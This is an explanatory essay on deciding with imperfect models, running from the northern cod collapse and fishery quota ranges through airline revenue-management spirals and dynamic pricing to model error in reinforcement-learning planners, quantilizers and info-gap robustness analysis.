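Canada managed the northern cod, which live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, with a fixed fishing rate. The stock supported catches averaging about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. Foreign trawlers then helped push the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock shrank. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast.

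The target was a fishing rate called F0.1, at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch from each young fish as it would in an unfished stock. F0.1 is lower than the rate that maximizes that catch, so it already included some caution. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992) equates it to about 16 per cent of the exploitable stock a year, while *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) gives about 20 per cent. Until 1983 managers aimed even lower, at 80 per cent of F0.1, to let the stock rebuild.

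The target did not protect the stock, because government scientists had greatly overestimated its size. In 1987 they put the biomass of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Three years later, they concluded that it had been only about 60 per cent of that. According to Harris, the actual fishing rate since 1977 had been at least double the target.

Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, explain how their own assessments went wrong. They had two measures of abundance, the catch rates of commercial trawlers and the government's research surveys. The surveys always implied a smaller stock. The assessors could not justify giving either measure more weight, and usually chose a figure midway between the two.

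Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones. The assessors already suspected that unusually cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 survey results too low, so the jump seemed plausible. The 1986 result turned out to be an anomaly, but with so few years of data it had a large effect on the 1987 estimate.

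Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) describe commercial catch rates that rose while the stock was declining. If managers use catch rates like these to estimate the stock, a quota set at a fixed 20 per cent of the estimate can become a fixed catch, because the estimate does not fall with the stock. Canada's quotas for northern cod stayed between 256,000 and 266,000 tonnes from 1984 to 1988. Shelton (2005) cautions that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the cod collapse against the data, and examines the one about catch rates in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*.

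### From the corrected estimate to the moratorium

By early 1989 the scientists had corrected the estimate. Fishing at F0.1 would now mean a catch of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000, a level meant to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". These are Emery's figures, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Quota | Reported catch |
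|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

The earlier optimism had made a large cut harder to make. In 1982 a federal task force had projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Walters and Maguire (1996) argue in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* that such forecasts encourage the industry to build too many boats and plants, which adds to overfishing. In 1990 the fisheries minister rejected a further cut in that year's quota because of the hardship it would cause.

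By 1992 the spawning stock was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. On 2 July the government announced emergency payments for about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers and a moratorium that was planned for two years but lasted until 2024.

The overestimate helps explain the quotas up to 1988, but from 1989 the government knowingly allowed more fishing than its target implied. *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 1999) cites simulations in which the stock would have declined severely even if Canada had kept to the fixed rate. Abandoning that rate may have turned a severe decline into a collapse.

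### Other explanations for the collapse

The reported catches are too small to explain how suddenly the cod disappeared from the surveys in 1990 and 1991. Lilly and colleagues give three possible explanations. The decline may have been more gradual than the surveys indicated, because the remaining fish had gathered where the survey ships would find them. Fishermen may have caught far more than they reported, including small fish that they threw back dead. Or more cod may have died of natural causes.

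The water was exceptionally cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed at about the same time. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, only 8 per cent of the fish would survive a year, even without fishing. The assessment's model allows for incomplete catch reports, but if it allows for too little unreported fishing, its estimate of natural mortality may include some deaths from fishing.

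Other researchers put more of the blame on fishing. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six collapsed Canadian cod populations and found no general shortage of young fish behind the collapses. They calculate that they would almost certainly have detected a 20 per cent reduction in young fish. This is evidence against poor breeding as the general cause, but it does not rule out a sudden rise in deaths among older fish.

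George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that the fisheries department had underestimated the role of overfishing, according to The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?*. The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?* reports that they had put comparable data into a different assessment model. Memorial University's *Shifting environmental conditions contribute to northern cod collapse and recovery* describes research led by Frédéric Cyr that treats overfishing as a significant cause of the collapse but finds that the environment contributed too.

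Lilly and colleagues report a similar judgement, that fishing was ultimately the major cause and that changes in the distribution and weight of the fish contributed. The wrong stock estimate was therefore one of several causes. It did most of its damage before 1989, by keeping the level of fishing well above the target while managers believed the stock was recovering.

### The stock in 2025 and 2026

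Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026 (95 per cent interval 423,000 to 696,000), up from 449,000 a year earlier. The reported catch in 2025 was 28,245 tonnes. In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes and announced that the stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

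The healthy zone begins at 80 per cent of the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In the logistic model, a stock of that size still yields 96 per cent of the maximum. The department gives a 70 per cent probability that the cod are above this threshold, but the threshold comes from the model and has fallen in successive assessments. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve by more than the growth in biomass alone would justify.

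Schijns and colleagues show how much the choice of model and data can matter. From five centuries of catches, they estimate a maximum sustainable yield of 380,000 tonnes a year, more than six times the new quota. Their logistic model keeps r and K constant over the whole period, while the department's model allows natural mortality to change. If the sea has become less productive, a standard based on the long record is too high, but if the standard is based on recent decades, managers may treat a depleted stock as normal.

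The department's sources of data still conflict. Catches have risen, but fishermen have not returned more of the tags that scientists attach to cod, and scientists still don't know why. The tagging data therefore imply less fishing, and hence a larger stock, than the surveys and catch reports do. Scientists left out the tagging data from 2020 onwards because including them made the estimates shift with each new year of data. When sources conflicted in the 1980s, their predecessors chose an estimate midway between them instead of dropping the more optimistic source, as scientists did this time.

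If removals are 42,867 tonnes a year, the total authorized for 2025–26, the department calculates a 36 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. If they are 64,301 tonnes a year, the chance is 44 per cent. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, opposed the size of the new quota out of concern for the stock's long-term sustainability.

### Pretty good yield and legal ranges

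Managers can accept a range of stock sizes that all give good catches instead of aiming for the single best size. Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, defines "pretty good yield" as at least 80 per cent of the maximum sustainable yield. Stocks generally provide it at 20 to 50 per cent of their unfished abundance, and this range depends little on the species' basic life history. In the logistic model, the range is 28 to 72 per cent.

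This is satisficing, and it allows for goals other than the size of the catch. According to Hilborn et al. (2012), halving fishing pressure from the level that gives the maximum yield reduces the yield by only 20 per cent. Fishing less may also protect species that are caught in the same nets but tolerate less fishing. If fleets maximized the yield of the whole ecosystem, up to 30 per cent of its fish species might collapse. Australia has chosen a target biomass 20 per cent above the level that gives the maximum yield, which would reduce the catch by 4 per cent in the logistic model.

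The European Union has put a narrower range into law. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises the EU, calculates this range as the fishing rates that give at least 95 per cent of the maximum sustainable yield in the long run. ICES also caps the range so that the spawning stock has no more than a 5 per cent chance of falling below the size at which reproduction suffers.

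Under the EU's 2018 plan for the North Sea, ministers must normally stay in the lower half of the range, up to the rate that gives the maximum yield. They may use the upper half only if the stock is above a set size and for one of three reasons: to meet the plan's objectives where fleets catch several species together, to prevent serious harm from interactions within or between species, or to keep quotas from changing by more than 20 per cent in a year.

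Conservation groups object that the upper half permits overfishing, since it lies above the rate that gives the maximum yield, and that ministers under pressure will be tempted to use it routinely. The long-run catch is no larger there. In the logistic example, rates of 15.5 and 24.5 per cent both yield 95,000 tonnes, but the higher rate leaves 37 per cent fewer fish in the sea. It also leaves less room for error. If the true stock is only 60 per cent of the estimate, as with northern cod in 1987, the results are:

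| Intended fishing rate | Yield if the estimate is right (tonnes) | Actual rate with the overestimate | Yield with the overestimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 95,000 | 25.9% | 91,000 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 33.3% | 56,000 |
| 24.5% | 95,000 | 40.8% | 0 |

With the weaker growth that Schijns and colleagues assume for small stocks, the middle rate would destroy the stock as well.

Defenders of the upper half reply that ICES's cap and the plan's conditions limit the danger, and that mixed fisheries need some flexibility. When the same nets catch several species, no set of quotas can keep every species fished at its best rate. For example, a trawler that catches cod and haddock together may have to stop when it reaches its cod quota, with much of the haddock uncaught.

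That is a good reason to have a range, but a weaker reason to use the top of it. The cap protects a stock only against errors included in the simulations used to set it. ECO Magazine's *Current Fish Stock Assessment Models Overestimate Productivity and Recovery Trajectory* reports a study that found that scientific catch recommendations around the world are often too optimistic. If overestimates are more common than underestimates, managers would do better to aim for the lower half of the range and save the upper half for exceptional cases.

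### When a simple model is good enough

A greatly simplified model of a fishery can still lead to a good policy. Moxnes's *Aggregate Versus Cohort Models* compares two models of the cod in the Barents Sea. The detailed one follows 13 age groups and includes cannibalism and the slower growth of crowded fish. The simple one is a version of the logistic model, with two numbers for the whole stock. For each model, Moxnes computed which rule for setting the yearly quota from the total biomass gives the fishery the highest value.

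If the detailed model is right, no values of the simple model's two parameters make it correct. Moxnes fitted the simple model to data simulated with the detailed one. The fitted curve peaked at about 0.82 million tonnes a year when the simulated fleet took 28 per cent of the stock a year, and at 1.15 million when it took 21 per cent, even though the detailed model of the fish was the same in both cases.

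The quota rules were nevertheless similar. When tested in the detailed model, the detailed model's own rule gives the fishery a value of 73.8 billion Norwegian kroner. The simple model's rule reduces this by 7.7 per cent if its two numbers come from historical data, and by 5.3 per cent if they come from the simulation with lighter fishing. Moxnes adds that the detailed model may not be the better one, so even these losses may be overstated.

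Both models share the same economic assumptions, which helps keep their rules similar. Large catches lower the price of fish and raise the cost of catching each tonne, so neither rule changes the catch very sharply as the stock changes. Steeply rising costs protected the firm from a misjudged price in the same way.

When Moxnes made the price and unit costs constant, the rules became very different. The simple model's rule sets each year's catch to bring the stock down to a fixed target. The detailed model's rule allows no fishing when the stock is below about 4 million tonnes and a very large catch when it is above that level. But the highest attainable value was nearly the same in the two models, at 90.8 and 91.4 billion kroner. Moxnes takes this as a rough sign that the detailed model's strategy gains little.

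Both rules assume that the manager knows the biomass, but Canada's managers did not know it. In other work, Moxnes found that errors in stock estimates greatly reduce a fishery's value if the quota rule stays the same. Adjusting the rule to the size of the errors removes about three quarters of the apparent benefit of more accurate estimates, and it costs less than improving the surveys. But managers can adjust the rule this way only if they know roughly how large the errors are, and in 1987 the scientists assessing northern cod did not know this.

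## Pricing and reinforcement learning with models re-estimated in use

Canada's scientists estimated the northern cod stock partly from the catch rates of the fleet whose quotas they were advising on. An airline that forecasts demand from its own ticket sales, or a robot that learns from its own movements, depends even more on data that its own policy produces. Because the policy affects the data used to re-estimate the model, an error in the model may shrink from one round to the next, or it may produce data that make it worse.

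### How an airline's forecasts spiral down

Airlines sell identical seats at a full fare and a discount fare, and hold some seats back for late customers who will pay more. Ken Littlewood of the airline BOAC devised the standard rule for this in 1972. If the discount fare is 70 per cent of the full fare, the airline should hold back one more seat only when the chance of selling it at the full fare is above 70 per cent. The rule needs a forecast of full-fare demand, which airlines usually base on past full-fare sales.

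Some customers who would pay the full fare buy a discount ticket when one is available. Full-fare sales therefore depend on how many discount seats the airline offers, but the forecasting model ignores this dependence. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed how full-fare sales, the number of seats held for full-fare customers and revenue then all fall from one flight to the next.

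Suppose a flight has 100 seats, a full fare of $300 and a discount fare of $200. Ten customers who will pay only the discount fare book first. Sixty flexible customers, who will pay the full fare if the discount is unavailable, come next, and twenty who need a full-fare ticket book last. The airline reserves as many seats for full-fare customers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight. It starts by reserving 80, the number of customers who would pay the full fare if there were no discount.

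| Flight | Seats held | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $24,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $23,000 |
| 7 and later | 20 | 70 | 20 | $20,000 |

On the first flight, ten flexible customers get discount seats, so the airline sells only 70 full-fare tickets. It takes this as a fall in demand and puts ten more discount seats on sale for the second flight, and ten more flexible customers buy them. By the seventh flight it is holding 20 seats and selling 20 full-fare tickets. Its forecasts are now perfect, but it earns $6,000 less per flight than it would by holding 90 seats. The airline can't tell from its recent sales that 60 of its discount customers would have paid $100 more.

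The ten seats that stay empty on each of the early flights drive this spiral, but a spiral can also occur when demand exceeds capacity. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in a conference paper of the same title, simulated a flight with 100 seats and an average of 150 customers, 50 of each type. The discount fare was 0.7 of the full fare, and the best number of seats to hold was 95. The airline's model had no flexible customers, which led the airline to hold 70. When the airline updated this number from its full-fare sales, it fell over the following flights to zero, the worst possible value.

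Average revenue, measured in full fares, is about 96.5 when the airline holds 95 seats, 91 when it holds 70 and 71 when it holds none. The wrong model therefore loses the airline 5.5 full fares at first, and updating it raises the loss to about 25. Updating increases the loss because the airline can rarely sell more full-fare tickets than the number of seats it holds for them, so it records demand at or below that number even on flights where it turned full-fare customers away.

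*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes the same spiral in stock control, where a firm that runs out of stock mistakes its sales for demand, orders less and runs out more often. It adds that any real inventory manager would correct such forecasts by judgement, which can interrupt the spiral.

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) reports that analysts at a large American airline made this kind of correction. The airline's pricing system treats each flight as if customers had no alternative to it, and tends to set prices too low. The analysts know this and inflate the demand forecasts they enter. Forecast bookings exceeded actual ones by 15 per cent on average, and by nearly 25 per cent well before departure.

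Even so, 38 per cent of flights had prices so low that a higher price would have brought in more revenue, according to the airline's demand model. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculate that changing only the inflation of the forecasts would not have been profitable. The deliberate error in the forecasts partly offsets the error in the pricing system, as the altered weights did for Orphanides and Williams's central bank. Full optimization would have raised revenue by about 14 per cent on the routes for which they could compute it.

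Later work treats the cause of the spiral as uncorrected in standard systems. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) lists the spiral among the harms of assuming that each fare has separate customers, and proposes models in which customers can switch between fares.

### A wrong demand model that finds the right price

Updating a wrong model can also lead to the best decision. In *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, Besbes and Zeevi (2012) study a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and assumes the relation is a straight line. In each round, the seller charges two slightly different prices, draws a line through the resulting sales and moves to the price that would maximize revenue if the line were correct.

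Suppose true demand at price p is e^(−0.5p), so the best price is 2. At a price of 4, demand is 0.135 and falls by 0.068 per unit of price. The line with that height and slope is 0.406 − 0.068p, which gives a best price of 3. Fitting a new line at 3 gives 2.5, and the next gives 2.25, so each round halves the distance from the true best price.

The final line is still a poor description of demand. At a price of 4 it predicts no sales at all. But at a price of 2 it has the same height and slope as the true curve, and the best price depends only on these. In general, if λ(p) is the true demand and r(p) = pλ(p) the revenue, each round changes the price by approximately

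r′(p) ÷ (−2λ′(p)).

Demand falls as the price rises, so −λ′(p) is positive and the price always moves in the direction that increases true revenue. It stops only where r′(p) = 0, which is the true optimum. The steps must not overshoot, however. Besbes and Zeevi require

λ(p)·|λ″(p)| ÷ 2λ′(p)² < 1

at every permitted price. Near the optimum, the left-hand side is the factor by which each round multiplies the displacement. It is ½ for the curve in the example.

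The result also requires a single best price inside the permitted range, demand that does not change over time, and extreme random fluctuations in sales that are rare. The seller must keep experimenting. The gap between the two prices must shrink, or the experiments would keep costing revenue, but slowly enough for the slope to remain measurable.

Under these conditions, the total revenue lost over T periods grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average loss per period falls towards zero. Even a seller who knows that demand is linear cannot, in general, make the total loss grow more slowly than √T. In simulations of 1,000 periods, the method earned 87 to 95 per cent of the maximum revenue when demand was linear, and 80 to 97 per cent when demand followed one of two kinds of curve.

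The line needs two adjustable numbers, its height at a price of zero and its slope. Suppose the seller fixes the height at its correct value, which is 1 in the example, and estimates only the slope. Starting from the best price of 2, the seller moves to 1.58, then 1.45, and settles at 1.39, where revenue is about 6 per cent lower. With some other demand curves, the price never settles. Besbes and Zeevi point out that the seller might then believe demand keeps changing, although the wrong model causes all the price swings.

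Old data can also prevent the method from working. Besbes and Zeevi ran it 1,000 times on the same demand curve with a starting price of 4.5. Prices after 10,000 periods clustered around 2 when the seller used only the latest round of sales. With all past sales, they varied less but clustered around 2.75, because sales at high prices kept the fitted line close to a part of the demand curve that no longer mattered.

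The linear seller succeeds because its model includes the effect of price on sales, and the experiments measure that effect close to the current price. The airline's model has no term for how holding more seats affects full-fare sales, so no amount of data would let it estimate that effect. In the example above, holding 90 seats on one flight and 80 on another would have produced 80 and 70 full-fare sales, which would have exposed the mistake. But experiments cost revenue in the short run. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) reports that modern airline systems choose prices only for revenue, without considering how those prices could improve demand estimates.

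### Wrong values and the right action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Some programs learn a model that predicts the reward and the next situation after each action, then use it to plan. The model with the smallest prediction error doesn't necessarily give the best policy. Suppose two actions are actually worth 10 and 9. A program would choose the better action if its model estimated their values at 5 and 4, but the worse one if the estimates were 9.4 and 9.6, which are much more accurate.

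Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, work out when a learner will choose correctly despite such errors. They begin with bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. In one example, the actions pay 20 and 3, but the model values them at 3θ and θ, where θ is a single number fitted to the data. Data from the first action alone give θ = 6.7, data from the second alone give θ = 3, and any mixture gives a value in between. The first action has the higher estimate in every case, so the learner always chooses correctly.

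The errors in the estimated rewards can be much larger than the difference between the true rewards. If the true rewards are 20 and 18 and the learner has tried both actions equally often, θ is 7.8 and the estimates are 23.4 and 7.8. The learner still chooses the better action, even though the second estimate is wrong by more than 10 and the true rewards differ by only 2. If the true rewards are 18 and 20 instead, the same model always leads to the wrong action.

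A linear model with d parameters can be fitted exactly to the rewards of any d actions that determine those parameters. Suppose every such fit ranks the best action first. Any least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these fits, so it also ranks the best action first, whatever mixture of data the learner has collected. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard learning methods then have total regret that grows only with √T, whereas in earlier worst-case results it grew in proportion to T. They also extend the idea to problems in which the best action depends on the circumstances or affects later choices.

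This condition breaks the loop that ruined the airline's forecasts, because the data produced by the policy can change the estimates but not the decision. It explains why badly wrong models sometimes work, but checking it requires knowing the true rewards, so a learner cannot use it in advance to tell whether a particular model is safe.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a less encouraging result about problems with many steps. The result covers large sets of policies, such as all those that choose each action with some fixed probability in each situation. Unless the model ranks every pair of policies in the true order, or rates them all the same, it ranks some pair in the wrong order. The same holds among nearly optimal policies. But the theorem only shows that such a pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be negligible, and the policy the planner chooses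 may not be one of them.

### Planning in a learned model

A planning program compares many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Like the investor subject to the optimizer's curse, it is likely to choose an option whose reward the model overestimates. Learned models make this worse because they can be very inaccurate about situations that are rare in their data, and an error there may make a useless action look excellent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how planners systematically find and exploit such errors.

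Errors also accumulate, because a model predicts several steps ahead by using its own predictions as inputs. If the prediction has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it has gone wrong is 10 per cent after ten steps and 63 per cent after a hundred.

The simulation lemma, a standard result from 2002, puts a limit on the damage. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let a reward k steps ahead count for γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the model's predicted rewards are off by at most r and it assigns at most a share e of the probability to the wrong next situations. For any one policy, the predicted total differs from the true total by at most

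r/(1 − γ) + γe/(1 − γ)².

The policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice this amount, because the model may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the chosen one, each by the full error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard formula counts some errors more than once, since a prediction that has already left reality cannot leave it again. They replace the limit on the error for one policy with

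1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

and prove that no smaller limit holds in general. With rewards known exactly, the limits on the loss from planning are:

| Probability misplaced | γ | Highest possible total | Standard limit on the loss | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 18.0 |

In the second row, the standard limit is useless because it exceeds the highest possible total, and the improved limit is barely informative. For small errors, the limits grow in proportion to the error, whereas the excess cost in linear-quadratic control grows with the square of the error. The planner here may be choosing between entirely different courses of action, so a small error can make it switch between them instead of slightly adjusting a smooth response.

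Both limits rise steeply with γ, which suggests planning less far ahead when the model is poor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and estimated a model of each from a small sample. They then computed policies with various discount factors and evaluated each policy in the true problem with γ = 0.99.

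With little data, policies computed with a lower discount factor did better than those computed with the true one. The loss fell as the discount factor increased from zero, then rose again as the factor approached 0.99. With more data, the best discount factor was higher.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If the rewards are known and a planner considers only the immediate one, usually only one policy can be optimal. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal once the discount factor is high enough. A planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to pick one that looks best only because of chance features of the sample.

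*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead one can safely plan. Suppose we accept that the model and reality may disagree about which of two policies is better, as long as the policies' values differ by no more than 1 in the model or in reality. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, any disagreement is guaranteed to stay within this tolerance for planning horizons, measured by 1/(1 − γ), of up to 11 steps. With 4 per cent misplaced, the limit is 6 steps. Planning 100 steps ahead requires an error of about 0.01 per cent.

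### Learned world models in 2026

Recent planners use world models, which learn from video or other sensor data to predict what will happen after an action. Some generate a video of each possible future, and developers often judge these models by how realistic the videos look. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested whether realistic videos lead to good decisions. In their main task, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a target. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the result of the best available action and 1 is the average result of a random one.

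Kim and colleagues compared a standard model with one they adjusted for planning. The standard model's videos were more realistic, but its regret was 3.1 times as high. Image quality was also a poor guide to individual decisions, as the 22 per cent with the sharpest videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

A better test combined the model's estimated error with a measure of how well the data covered the actions being compared. It approved a decision only if the predicted advantage was large enough given both. Average regret was 0.06 for approved decisions and 0.38 for the others. The test also worked on a much larger video model, where the figures were 0.016 and 0.245.

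Coverage largely determined which remedies worked. When only 0.5 per cent of the training clips showed anything other than the robot's default action, regret was 0.77 when the planner compared 128 actions, no better than the 0.75 when it compared 16. When 5 per cent of the clips showed other actions, the same increase in search reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30.

For the poorly covered case, Kim and colleagues collected 300 new clips in several ways and retrained the model each time. Regret started at 0.73 and fell to:

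| Where the new clips came from | Regret |
|---|---|
| Actions missing from the data | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| Actions that the model rated best | 0.34 |
| Actions about which the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The same policy as before | 0.38 |

The airline's sales records had a similar gap because they included no flights on which it had held enough seats. More data from the same policy helped the robot somewhat, because that policy still occasionally tried other actions.

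A planner's own failures can also provide the missing data. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm whose world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp had missed. The planner exploited this error, and better search could not fix the problem. Retraining the model on the planner's failed attempts, and then the planner on the new model, raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another. The researchers still don't know when such exploitation will return.

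This kind of correction works best for optimistic errors. If the model overrates an action, the planner tries it, and the failure shows up in the data. But the planner avoids actions that the model underrates, so it may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The airline's model made this second kind of error when it underrated the revenue from holding more seats. Some deliberate experimentation is therefore necessary even when a system learns from all its failures.

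Current planners are still commonly optimistic. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted and actual returns of several planning methods and found that all of them overestimated returns, by roughly 2.1 units for ten-step plans and 2.5 for thirty-step plans. Some of the overestimate came from a training method that deliberately favours high outcomes. A planner that used the model's gradients to improve its plans was no more prone to exploit the model's errors than one that sampled plans at random, even though gradients might seem likely to lead a planner to those errors.

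Planning less far ahead does not always help. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first image and then relied on its own predictions reached its goal in 23 per cent of attempts when it planned five steps ahead and 36 per cent when it planned thirty. The longer horizon took six times as much computation. Letting the five-step planner observe the real outcome after every step helped only a little, because five predicted steps gave it little information about how to reach a distant target. Shortening the horizon reduces the effect of model error but also hides later consequences, and in this task the second effect was larger.

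Restricting a planner's search can reduce its exploitation of model errors without shortening the horizon. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses a world model mainly to judge plans that another component proposes, and allows only short corrections to them. This improved control although the world model stayed the same. The model's errors evidently did less harm when the planner could not search freely for plans that the model overrated.

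### When the objective itself is wrong

A planner with a perfect model can still do damage if its objective omits something important, because the action with the highest score may be much worse than its score suggests. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers to address this problem in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take, ranks them by the flawed objective and chooses at random from the best fraction q. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected hidden damage is at most 1/q times its ordinary average, provided the damage is never negative. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 does hidden damage of 1,000, an average of 0.1. If the harmful actions have the highest scores, a maximizer chooses one every time and causes damage of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one at most 1 per cent of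 the time, for an expected damage of at most 10. A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee, and the guarantee offers little protection if ordinary actions are already dangerous. It also weakens over a series of choices, because each choice can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by up to 1/q.

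## Info-gap analysis and the robustness of a computed optimum

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on a known distribution of ordinary actions. Info-gap analysis is meant for decisions where there are no trustworthy probabilities and the only starting point is a best estimate that may be badly wrong. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it as a form of robust satisficing. The decision-maker sets a good enough result, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still achieve that result.

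### The robustness function

Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, begins with a best estimate of the uncertain quantity and surrounds it with sets U(h) of values the quantity might really have, where h measures the size of the error. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set includes all the smaller ones. There is usually no largest set, because the analyst doesn't claim to know how large the error could be.

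The analyst then sets a requirement τ, the highest acceptable loss. The robustness of an action a is the largest error at which it is still certain to meet the requirement:

robustness of a = the largest h for which L(a, θ) ≤ τ at every θ in U(h).

An action that misses the requirement even when the estimate is right has zero robustness. The analyst prefers the available action with the highest robustness.

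Ben-Haim's first example is a beam fixed to a wall at one end, with a load spread evenly along it. The designer has a fixed amount of material and wants to minimise the highest stress in the beam. The best shape tapers steadily from the wall to the tip, which makes the stress the same throughout. The true load may differ from the estimate by an unknown amount. If the designer allows a stress 20 per cent above the minimum, the tapered beam is safe as long as the load nowhere exceeds the estimate by more than 20 per cent.

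### What the zero-robustness theorem proves

If the designer instead sets the limit at the minimum stress, any excess load can push the stress over it. Ben-Haim proves more generally that the computed optimum has zero robustness when the requirement equals the performance the model predicts for it. With no error, this optimum only just meets the requirement. Ben-Haim assumes that the worst possible loss rises whenever the set of possible errors grows, so every h above zero includes some case that violates the requirement.

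The proof does not require the option to be optimal. Ben-Haim first proves the result for any option judged against its own predicted performance, and the theorem about the optimum is a special case. Ben-Haim concedes that the shortfall may be slight but still concludes that designers should move away from the optimum. Unless they are convinced that their models hide no uncertainty, Ben-Haim calls choosing it "just wishful thinking".

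The tracking loss c(a − θ)² shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Let the estimate of θ be e, and let the true value lie anywhere within h of it. In the worst case the error is on the far side of the estimate from the action, and the loss is c(|a − e| + h)². Setting this equal to τ gives

robustness = √(τ/c) − |a − e|.

With a requirement of 40, an action equal to the estimate tolerates an error of 2 if c is 10 and an error of 20 if c is 0.1, so a sharper loss tolerates less error. But the most robust action is the computed optimum, a = e, whatever the curvature and the requirement. Moving one unit away from it lowers the tolerance from 2 to 1 in the sharp case and from 20 to 19 in the flat one.

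The predicted loss at the computed optimum is zero, and requiring a loss of zero leaves no robustness in either case. But even with the sharper loss function, an error of 0.01 would produce a loss of only 0.001. The theorem is a good reason not to promise the predicted result, but not by itself a reason to choose a different action.

The beam leads to the same conclusion. Ben-Haim shows that for a given amount of material, the tapered shape is also the most robust, whatever the stress limit. To gain a margin without relaxing the limit, Ben-Haim adds the same extra thickness along the whole beam. This requires 19 per cent more material to tolerate a load 20 per cent above the estimate. Scaling up the taper instead requires only 9.5 per cent more for the same tolerance, so the designer should keep the optimal shape and make the beam heavier.

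### When a different option is more robust

Robustness can change the choice when the option with the better prediction is also more sensitive to error. Suppose option A loses 1 + 10h when the error is h, and option B loses 3 + 2h. A is better if the estimate is right. Its robustness is (τ − 1)/10 and B's is (τ − 3)/2:

| Highest acceptable loss | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates |
|---|---|---|
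| 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The robustness curves cross at an error of 0.25, where both options lose 3.5. Someone who can accept a loss of 6 should choose B, and someone who can accept only 3.2 should choose A. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves for linear models with symmetric errors that two curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better prediction is the more sensitive one. With the tracking loss, the curves never cross, because moving away from the estimate worsens the prediction and gives no protection against error.

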